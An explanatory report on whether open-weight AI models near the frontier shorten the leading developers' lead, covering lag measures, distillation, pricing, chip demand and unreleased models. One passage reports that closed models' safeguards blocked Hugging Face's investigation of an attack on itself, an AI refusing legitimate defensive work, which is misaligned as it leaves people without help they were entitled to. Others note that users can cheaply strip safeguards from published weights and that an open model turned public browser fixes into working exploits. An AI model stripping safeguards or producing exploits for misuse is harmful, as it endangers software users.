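# Open-weight AI models near the frontier: whether they shorten the leaders' lead, and how chip markets react

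## What open-weight models are and how a lead is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and customers can use it only through a service. The strongest models are closed and come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai have published the weights of models that are nearly as strong. Since DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, investors and policymakers have asked whether such releases shorten the lead of the top developers and of the firms that sell chips and cloud computing, and how they affect expected chip demand.

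### Weights and what comes with them

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights step by step so that its predictions improve. The finished weights are stored as a very large file, and whoever has the file can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes.

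"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a version for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it, according to Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI*. An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and part of the code, so a user can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Press coverage often ignores the difference. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights.

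Licenses also differ, and some forbid certain uses, but they do little to prevent those uses once the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's terms prohibited it. It also stresses that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards at little cost. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous skill out of circulation therefore has to act before publication. In October 2026, for example, Moonshot cut hacking data before it released its model's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

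The main open-weight releases since 2023, by the date on which the weights came out:

- Llama 2 (Meta): July 18, 2023
- Mistral 7B (Mistral AI): September 27, 2023
- Llama 3.1 405B (Meta): July 23, 2024
- DeepSeek-V3: December 26, 2024
- DeepSeek R1: January 20, 2025
- Llama 4 (Meta): April 5, 2025
- Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI): July 11, 2025
- gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI): August 5, 2025
- DeepSeek-V3.2: December 1, 2025
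- Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI): January 27, 2026
- GLM-5 (Z.ai): February 11, 2026
- Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI): April 20, 2026
- GLM-5.2 (Z.ai): June 2026
- Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI): July 27, 2026
- GLM-5.3 (Z.ai): by August 2026
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017: October 2026
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI): early November 2026

### Who can run a model with trillions of parameters

A model's developer pays to train it. Whoever runs the finished model pays for inference, the computation needed to answer each request. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, much more speculatively, that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it, but they still have to pay for inference, which is expensive for the largest models.

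Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters are in 896 blocks called "experts", and the model uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so only about 103 billion parameters are used for any one token. This saves arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must stay in memory. AMD (2026), the chip designer, calculated on the day of release that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. They fit on one server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips, each with 288 GiB of memory. On each chip, the weights take up 191 GiB, and a single request with a million tokens of context adds about 14 GiB.

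That is enough to start the model and check that it works, but serving many customers takes more. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of widely used inference software, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips and recommends several servers for production traffic. K3 can also run on older chips if there are enough of them. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 Nvidia H100s at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use.

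So anyone can download and run K3 without Moonshot's permission, but in practice the people who run it are cloud companies, large firms, governments and well-funded laboratories, and individuals rent access from one of them. Unlike with a closed model, many hosts can offer the same model and compete on price. Some smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that these models matched the frontier, the best capability available at a given date, within a year or less.

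### Three kinds of lead

An AI company can be ahead because its models are better, because it earns more, or because the industry depends on its chips and data centers. The companies that hold these leads only partly overlap, and one lead can shrink without the others shrinking.

The capability lead is the easiest to observe because outsiders can test the models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that when Moonshot published K3's weights, the model ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

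Revenue can lag behind capability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it received. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. If they are right, open-weight models were near the frontier for a year and a half before they could threaten the leaders' revenue.

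Usage figures alone do not establish a lead, because a token on a cheaper model brings in less money. People's Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in the result, reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Xinhua puts K3's price at a third of Claude Fable 5's, so a seller of K3 would need three times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

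Chip designers such as Nvidia, memory makers and the large cloud companies hold the supply lead. An open-weight model can take customers from Anthropic while the hosts that serve it buy more Nvidia chips, which reduces Anthropic's lead and extends Nvidia's. The supply lead is in danger only when good models no longer need the leaders' hardware. There are early signs of this in China. Meituan, a delivery company, released a trillion-parameter model in June 2026 that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, and followed it in November with LongCat-2.5, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The vLLM guide also links to a version of K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips.

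### Months and points

A capability lead can be expressed as a gap in scores or a lag in time. The capability gap is the difference in test score between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. On a chart of scores over time, the gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the lag is the horizontal distance. Epoch AI measures both with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks.

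If the leader advances steadily, the two are related by a simple division:

lag = capability gap ÷ the leader's pace

If the best closed model gains 24 points a year and the best open-weight model is 8 points behind, the open-weight model is where the leader was four months ago. If the leader's pace then doubles to 48 points a year and the gap widens to 12 points, the lag falls to three months, because 12 points is a quarter of a year's progress at the new pace. The gap has grown in points but shrunk in months, so a journalist could report that the lead has grown or that it has shrunk.

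Real frontiers move in jumps, so the gap in points and the lag in time can diverge even over a few days. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, about 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap to OpenAI's best model grew to almost 8 points, while the lag grew by three days. The two measures also diverged in a June 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's index, whose points are not comparable with Epoch's. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) matched GLM-5.2, at 51 points, to a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already scored 60.

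The right measure depends on the decision. A company choosing a model today needs to know the gap, since it can buy the better model now and doesn't need to know when the weaker one would have been the best available. The lag is more useful to a government preparing for a capability to spread.

Choices made before any testing affect the measured lag. K3.1 Pro was on sale through Moonshot's own service from October 23, 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, so a lag counted to the weights is up to twelve days longer than one counted to the launch. The frontier normally means the best *released* model, although the leading developers do not always release their strongest. The lag also depends on the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions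 developers cannot train on.

### Why the length of a lead matters for governance

A larger lead gives a developer more time for safety testing. A developer four months ahead can spend six weeks on extra safety tests and still release first. If it were only one month ahead, those tests would let a competitor release first, so it may be tempted to skip them.

The lead also gives everyone else warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Training the very best model keeps getting more expensive, she argues, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. She therefore thinks it is hopeless to try to keep a given capability, such as help with hacking a power grid, away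 from bad actors forever. She favors using the buffer to build defenses and lengthening it with modest delays.

How much time is enough depends on the defense. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives selected defenders a new model first and publishes the weights after a period τ. The head start is worth something only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before publication and before capable adversaries find a substitute elsewhere. If both of those times are random with constant rates, μ for the defenders and λ for the adversaries, the chance of success is

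μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, adversaries take a little over a year on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95 per year). If defenders have a four-month window and need three months on average, their chance of finishing in time is about 65 percent. Halving the window lowers it to 45 percent. If the defense takes a year on average, the chance is only about 25 percent even with the four-month window. The defenders' times here are invented for illustration, but real defenses also vary widely in how long they take. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggests that a few weeks may have been enough for software makers such as Mozilla to find and patch flaws with a private version of Mythos, a closed model. Vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer.

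Even in software, the buffer has to last until users have the update, not just until developers write the patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organization's findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

A longer lag can hurt some defenders, however. In Commey's model, withholding weights leaves adversaries with an access advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do, as a state agency plausibly could against a software project's volunteer maintainers. The think tank CEPA cites the case of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on itself after the safeguards of closed American models had blocked its attempts. But opportunistic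 attackers with no other route to the capability gain the most from publication. Commey finds that each release policy he compares is best under some parameter values.

### Closeness and its causes

Measuring a small lag between open-weight models and the frontier does not show whether publishing weights helps rivals catch up. That would require knowing how large the lag would be if the same developers had kept their weights private. They might have caught up anyway, through their own research or through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs and requires only access to a closed model's service.

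Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was offered only as a service, scored 149.1 in Epoch AI's data in spring 2026, between Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (148.2) and K2.6 (151.6). A developer can evidently get about as near the frontier without publishing its weights. But Alibaba's engineers could study everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot had published, so the case does not prove that publication is irrelevant. Published weights do save some people work. For example, a group in Singapore built a language model for Southeast Asia on top of an earlier Qwen, which widened access to AI but did not bring anyone nearer the frontier.

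### How a model release can move chip shares

A chip company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so a new model can move the price without changing current orders. If a model appears to match the best at a fraction of the cost, investors may conclude that AI will need less computing than they had thought, that large cloud companies will cut their planned spending on data centers, and that chip orders and profits will be lower than expected. They then sell, as they did after R1 in January 2025. Each of these conclusions can be wrong. The low cost figure may include only part of what the developer spent, cheaper answers may increase requests so much that total computing rises, and cloud companies may keep building because they fear falling behind. The model may also be cheap to use but demanding to host. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*,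 noted that K3 needs serious hardware to deploy at scale and expected memory makers to benefit whether open or closed models prevailed.

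## The case that open-weight releases shorten the lead

Less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether it had changed his plans. He answered that OpenAI would produce better models, but that "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, 2025). Altman was talking about capability, but others have since argued that open-weight releases also take away the leaders' pricing power, which leaves them less money for their next models.

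By the summer of 2026, it was a common view that open-weight releases shorten the leaders' lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says open models have caught up on capability and price, although its own figures put the best one three points behind the closed leader. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, argues that open models only need to be good enough. He admits a bias toward open source, which comes from having watched the free operating system Linux displace the commercial Solaris. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites a May statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later, which Axios took as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. The comparison is loose, because K3 rivaled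 the leaders on general benchmarks and Amodei was speaking only of cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which is within Amodei's range.

Anthropic, one of the leaders, has conceded part of this case. In July 2026, when American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement that opposed the ban and acknowledged that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition".

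Some in the market worry that AI models will become a commodity like wheat or crude oil, with buyers seeing no difference between sellers and choosing on price. Cloutier and colleagues write that this would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins" if open models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost. The paper's own view of the leaders is less pessimistic, but it also reports that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new generation, which is the kind of trend behind the worry.

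### A stronger starting point for rivals

Developers first pretrain a large model on a huge body of text, then train it in shorter stages to reason, write code or use tools. A rival that downloads published weights can skip pretraining and spend its computing power on the later stages. If the developer has also published a technical report, the rival can see which methods worked and skip many experiments that would have failed. The rival then reaches a given level of capability sooner and has money left to go further.

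A rival can save a lot of money by starting from a published model. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta then gave away (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). For DeepSeek, he gives about $5.6 million for the base model and $294,000 for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A rival that started from the published base model would have saved 95 percent of the combined DeepSeek cost. Most of these DeepSeek figures come from the company, and other analysts have questioned them. They also exclude earlier research and trial runs, though a rival with the technical report would avoid some of that cost too.

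But the rival starts from the best *open* model, which is itself behind the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues describe catching up as a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance, and others then work out what it did and copy it. At first nobody has published the advance, so the first open-weight developer to match it has to figure out most of it independently. Publication then helps later developers, so its direct effect is to put more companies just behind the leader. The lag shrinks only if some of them use what they saved to cover the remaining distance.

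Rivals have other ways to learn. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, lists public research papers, computing that anyone can rent and top researchers who move between companies. If published weights matter more than these, the strongest new models should descend from earlier open ones or reuse their designs. Several developers should also reach the same level within months of a good open release, and rivals should fall further behind the leaders when an important developer stops publishing weights.

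### Open models as teachers

A company that wants to distill a closed model has to buy its answers. The seller's terms usually forbid customers to train a competing model on them, and the seller can limit the volume, hide the model's reasoning or close the account. A developer can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so nobody can cut off its access, and many licenses allow training other models on the output. R1 had a permissive license and, unusually for the time, displayed its reasoning. A developer could have R1 solve a million mathematics problems, keep the solutions with correct answers and train another model on the full reasoning. A developer with the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token, which is more informative than the finished text.

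According to Anthropic's statement, distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. Anthropic was referring to distillation from closed American models. By the same reasoning, developers who distill from open models can't get as far, because the best open model is already behind the frontier. Open models can help the many developers below that level catch up, but they do less for the developer of the best open model, which can only copy the closed leaders.

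Rivals are harder to stop from catching up when they can distill from open-weight models. Anthropic wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), Nvidia and 24 other organizations defend distillation as a normal technique and ask for narrow rules against unlawful copying. If a crackdown on copying from closed models succeeded and the lag hardly changed, open-weight models or the rivals' own research would have been enough to keep pace. If the lag grew, the open-weight developers had been relying on closed models, and publishing weights had mattered less than it seemed.

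### Free models and the leaders' prices

Open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price," writes the analyst Nick Patience in *Patience on AI* (2026). Anyone who thinks a host of an open model charges too much can rent chips and undercut it. Competition therefore keeps the price near the cost of renting the chips, as Taboga points out, whereas the developer of a closed model can charge as much as its customers will pay. Once an open model is good enough for a task, a closed developer can't charge much more for that task without losing customers.

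In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Martin Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs. When a generic is available, he writes, drug companies cut their prices to near the generic's and earn their premium on newer treatments. He expects that a huge number of customers would switch to open models, especially for less demanding work, if the leading AI companies raised prices fivefold overnight.

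Closed rivals push prices down too. In June 2025, according to 心怡, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 percent. Both models were closed. 心怡 also counts 21 changes in 39 months at the top of LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. So a leader may lose its exclusive position to another closed developer well before an open model arrives. Alderson thinks open weights still matter because a handful of closed sellers could end up keeping prices high together. They can't do that for long if any cloud company can offer a comparable model, and nobody can withdraw published weights to restore the old price.

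Price cuts are an uncertain sign of lost profit, however. In August 2026 Alderson reported in *The summer of open weights* that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent and that of its flagship by 20 percent. OpenAI may have given up margin to keep customers, but Alderson also credits efficiency gains and spare capacity. A low price can also be an investment. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a company that adapts a developer's AI for its own users and gets better at this with experience. If that experience is specific enough to the developer's AI, the developer does best to charge little at first, so that the company gains experience and stays when a rival appears, and earn the money back later. If the experience carries over to a rival's AI, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer.

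Falling list prices are therefore not enough to establish the commoditization argument. If the argument is right, the leaders' gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) should shrink on any task an open model can do, and prices should fall faster after open releases than after equally good closed ones.

### An example with a ten-month and a four-month window

Falling margins shorten the capability lead only if they leave the leader with less to spend on its next model. The following numbers are invented. A developer spends $3 billion to train a model, which then earns $1 billion a month in gross profit for as long as nothing comparable is free. Call that period the exclusivity window. In the simplest version, an open model of equal quality then appears and the profit stops. The money left for the next model is

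money left = monthly gross profit × months in the window − training cost

| Invented case | Gross profit | Training cost | Left for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-month window | $10 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 4-month window | $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 4-month window, then a fifth of the profit for 6 months | $5.2 billion | $3 billion | $2.2 billion |

The window shrinks by 60 percent, but the money left shrinks by 86 percent, because the developer has to recover the training cost first however long the window lasts. If the next model costs $6 billion, the developer with ten months can pay for it and have $1 billion left, while the developer with four months has to raise $5 billion from investors. The last row shows a smaller loss and is probably more realistic, since some customers stay after a free alternative appears, but the developer can still pay for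 only about a third of the next model.

Epoch AI has measured an average lag of roughly four months since January 2026. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in early December. With a three-month lag, the developer in the example only breaks even.

A leader may be able to charge a premium for longer than rivals take to match its benchmark scores, though. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) gives benchmark leads a half-life of six to 12 months but says that switching costs do not fade in the same way. For example, a bank that has built its software around one model won't replace it as soon as another matches its score.

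The leaders also don't pay for each model out of the profits of the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. With that much cash, Anthropic can pay for its next training run even if its current model earns nothing. But investors supply the money because they expect profits later, and Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. If open models catch up quickly, the company would be hurt when it next needs to raise money, perhaps years after the open release that caused the trouble. In the meantime its research budget could keep growing, and anyone looking only at the budget would conclude that open models had done no harm.

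### Any cloud and any chip

A closed model's developer decides which clouds sell the model and which chips run it. When a developer publishes the weights instead, a cloud company with no strong model of its own can start selling one, and a chip designer can adapt the model to its own hardware, as AMD did for K3. Customers can change hosts without changing models. Each time engineers get a large model working on a different kind of chip, their software makes the next model easier to move, and customers depend less on the leading chip designer. Nvidia and the other signatories promise this kind of competition in chips, cloud computing and applications, as well as among model developers.

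Nvidia, the leading chip designer, promotes open-weight models even though they threaten its own position. 心怡 attributes this to commercial interest, since Nvidia and Microsoft sell computing and cloud services and sell more of both when models are cheap and widely used. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* makes a similar point about Nvidia's own open models. Nvidia can offer them at low cost because its main goal is to sell chips, and this may put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Economists call this commoditizing the complement: when people use two products together, the seller of one gains if the other becomes cheap.

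Alderson goes further, arguing that hosts such as Fireworks, Together and Cloudflare compete to get the most tokens out of each chip, and that whichever host does so wins on price, no matter who trained the model. Computing was scarce in the summer of 2026, so he thinks pricing power lay with whoever had spare electricity and chips. If he is right, open weights move profit from the companies that train models to the companies that own computing, at least while chips are scarce.

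For the supply lead to shrink as well, other designers' chips would have to run a growing share of open-model workloads, and a larger share than they run of closed-model workloads. Nvidia's margins would also have to come under pressure. Rising chip sales alone would not show whether the lead had shrunk, since Nvidia could sell more every year and still lose ground to AMD or Huawei.

### Earlier releases by the leaders

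When an open model matches a leader's current product, the leader can restore its premium by releasing a better one. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that the average interval between leading releases fell from 213 days up to 2024 to 120 days in the next period. They also calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the period that began in 2025. Taboga also describes rapid product releases by American companies after K3.

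Releasing a model sooner uses up part of a leader's head start, even though it moves the public frontier up and so appears to lengthen the lead. That part consists of models the company has trained but not yet released, which outsiders can't see. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it, work out how its developer trained it and distill it, so an earlier release lets them start catching up earlier.

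It is less clear whether open models are making the leaders move faster. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hardest with each other, and Cloutier and colleagues describe the shorter intervals as part of that competition. If open models are an important cause, the leaders' releases should cluster in the weeks after strong open-weight releases, and the time between the end of a model's training and its release should keep shrinking.

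Leaders can also respond by publishing weights themselves. Taboga counts the open models that American developers released after R1 as partly a response to it. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed when it published gpt-oss, so it could compete for customers who wanted open weights without releasing its best models. But rivals can build on and learn from such a model as they can from any other open model, which adds to the pressure that prompted its release.

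### Where the effects conflict

Lower margins leave a leader with less money for research, but competition gives it a reason to spend more. With a ten-month window, the invented developer can release a new $3 billion model every ten months, which costs an average of $3.6 billion a year and leaves $8.4 billion of its $12 billion annual gross profit. If open releases cut the window to four months, it has to release a model every four months to keep the same gross profit, so it spends $9 billion a year and keeps $3 billion. Its revenue lead is shorter, but the frontier advances faster and its capability lead may not shrink at all. It also has far less money for an ambitious project or a bad year.

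If the leader can't afford that pace, it slows down, and the two measures of its capability lead, the gap in points and the lag in months, then diverge for a while. Suppose the leader and the open-weight developers both gain 24 points a year, with the open models 8 points behind, and the leader's pace then halves. If the open-weight developers keep their pace, the gap starts to shrink at once and closes in eight months. The lag stays at four months for the first four months, because the open models are still reaching levels the leader passed before it slowed down, and then it falls.

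However, the open-weight developers might slow down too. In the cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe, each round of catching up begins with an advance by a leading developer. If low margins led to fewer advances, the other developers would have less to copy and would have to discover more on their own. They would get closer to the frontier, but the frontier would be moving more slowly, so the shorter lead would not mean that powerful AI was spreading any sooner.

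## The case that leading developers keep their lead

People who expect the leaders to stay ahead argue that a developer finishes training a model before publishing its weights, so the release shows how far the developer has caught up but does not bring it closer to the frontier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, and the model was equally good on both dates. Publication may then help other developers, but by that time the leaders are usually well into their next models.

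The leading developers keep their lead as a small group, though first place changes hands within it. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) for about a year, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, topped it for a little over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since GPT-4 lost first place, the median stay there has been about seven weeks. But Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. A company in the group can also fall well behind and catch up. In September 2026, Google's new model scored 23 points above the company's previous large model and drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*.

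### Why a follower comes close but does not pass

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, sets out the argument that greater computing power keeps the leaders ahead. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with so much less computing can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs, but only inventing better methods can take it past the leaders. None of these approaches can close such a large gap unless it helps the follower much more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much computing power.

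Ho doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders. He credits DeepSeek with clever ways of saving computing power and thinks scarcity encourages small developers to take risks that a leader would avoid in a very expensive training run. But researchers need computing power to test ideas, and AI companies use more of it on experiments than on final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

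Followers can copy new models quickly, but the leaders keep improving theirs in the meantime. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Several developers had reasoning models within months of o1. Yet even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. The leaders can also study open models, which weakens the argument that publication helps rivals most.

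Ho thinks distillation helps followers more than the other two routes, perhaps letting them get several times as much out of their computing power. He estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, while DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Those models did not match R1, which scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 62.1 percent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage but does not remove it.

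An invented example shows how such a disadvantage can produce a steady lag. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing, but copying makes the follower's computing go four times as far. The follower is then short by a factor of 2.5. If effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows tenfold a year on both sides, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

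log(2.5) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.4 years

That is a little under five months, and the lag stays constant as long as the ratio does. If the leader's advantage in computing grew to twentyfold, the lag would rise to more than eight months. Ho suspects that the capability gap has been steady because the overall difference in computing has been roughly constant. He wrote in April 2026, before K3, and called his evidence limited.

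K3 came closer to the leading models than many expected. But on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers choose which results to publish, so this comparison probably favors K3, but K3 had at least come close to matching GPT-5.6 Sol.

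### Revenue that pays for more computing

The leaders' budgets have grown very fast so far, although proponents of the commoditization argument expect cheap open models to leave the leaders with less money for research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's page of recent findings, *Our latest work*. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. With more revenue, the companies can buy more computing, which produces better models and then more revenue.

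Customers provide data as well as revenue. According to the newsletter Gradient Flow, people who use American models for serious work generate detailed data about where the models fail, which the developers use to train better ones. A follower with fewer demanding customers gets less of this data, and distillation can't fully replace it. Growing budgets don't disprove the commoditization argument, however, because investors can fund them for years despite thin margins.

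### New kinds of models reopen the gap

A leader can also open a new gap by changing how it trains models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A rival that had just caught up with GPT-4o's pretraining would have been 22 points behind o3.

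Epoch AI finds that progress at the frontier sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, came next. The open-weight model R1 had narrowed the gap in reasoning by January 2025, but SemiAnalysis thinks open-weight models could not do much agentic work until K3 and GLM-5.3.

Followers seem better at catching up than at inventing something new. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people who say that many Chinese developers start from DeepSeek's open base model and close the remaining gap in later training. By that account, China's chance of inventing a new kind of model depends heavily on DeepSeek. But others copied o1 quickly, so to stay ahead, the leaders have to find each new invention before rivals finish copying the last.

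### The lead that outsiders cannot see

Estimates of the lag usually compare an open-weight model with the best closed model on sale, but the leaders have better models that they haven't released. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data that the company had kept secret. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts. They scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the ECI. Fable 5.2, the best Anthropic model on sale, scored 179.4.

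The November model was therefore 6.9 points ahead of any model Anthropic's customers could use. Anthropic's internal scores had risen 10.5 points in three months, so at that pace the model was about two months ahead of Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than its best public one. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so the full lag is the public lag plus the difference in how far each side's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. Nobody outside the companies can calculate that difference.

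An unreleased model is already useful to its developer. Anthropic's employees already work with the November model, and rivals can't distill one they can't access. But 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights. If the leaders make many such delays and the followers don't, the leaders will give up part of their lead.

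### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the company with the best model gets the most help. Ho called this effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" in April 2026, but expected it to grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean better models.

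Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

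*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain it, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, offered another explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled once, so Anthropic's doubling may also have come from large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI's. If so, Anthropic was catching up with another leader, and its speedup is not a sign that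 AI tools lengthen a lead. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

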